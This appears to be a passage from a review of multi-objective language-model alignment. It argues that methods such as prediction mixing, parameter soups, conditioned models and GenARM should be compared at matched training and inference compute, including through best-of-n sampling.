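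Prediction mixing and parameter mixing need the same experts, so prediction mixing saves no training compute to offset the extra compute it uses from the first token. It also takes more compute than a conditioned model like MAESTRO, both to train and to serve. It is worth using in place of either only if it produces better responses or combines models that can't be merged, such as experts of different sizes.

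### Comparisons at equal computation

Most comparisons give each method one response per prompt, which favors methods that do more computation per token. A fairer test would let the model that needs less computation use the difference for best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses, scoring them with reward models using the requested weights, and returning the best. A conditioned model could generate two responses when compared with a mixture of two experts. Scoring them would add some computation, but the reward models are often much smaller than the language model.

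If weighted rewards for the same prompt follow a normal distribution, the better of two responses scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three scores 0.85 above. These gains could easily change how methods rank. In the three-objective test by Shi and colleagues, MOD's largest lead over Rewarded Soups was 0.17. MOD ran three experts, so a soup could have generated three responses with the same computation. If its weighted rewards had a standard deviation of 0.2, keeping the best of the three would have erased that lead. This assumes that sampled responses are as good on average as the greedy ones in the test.

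This comparison would also need a separate scorer and a report of drift from the reference model. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the model that writes the responses is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.43 for three responses and 1.84 for 16.

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with best-of-16 sampling for one overall preference. GenARM did better with base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, even though best-of-16 used about 16 times as much computation. Part of GenARM's lead may come from how far each method moved from the base model, since best-of-16 can't move far and GenARM has no such limit.

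Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues compared methods with the same inference budget on tasks with several objectives. Their method, HIA, makes fewer calls to the language model by using a lightweight prompt optimizer and reward predictions that need little compute. It did better than best-of-n sampling, beam search and greedy decoding. This supports using computation selectively, but the comparison didn't include a conditioned model or a mixture of experts.

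An equal-computation test should also match training budgets. MAESTRO used less than half the GPU time of the two experts in a soup, so it could have trained for twice as long within the same budget. Gupta and colleagues matched training budgets, but none of these studies matched both training and serving computation between a conditioned model and a prediction mixture.
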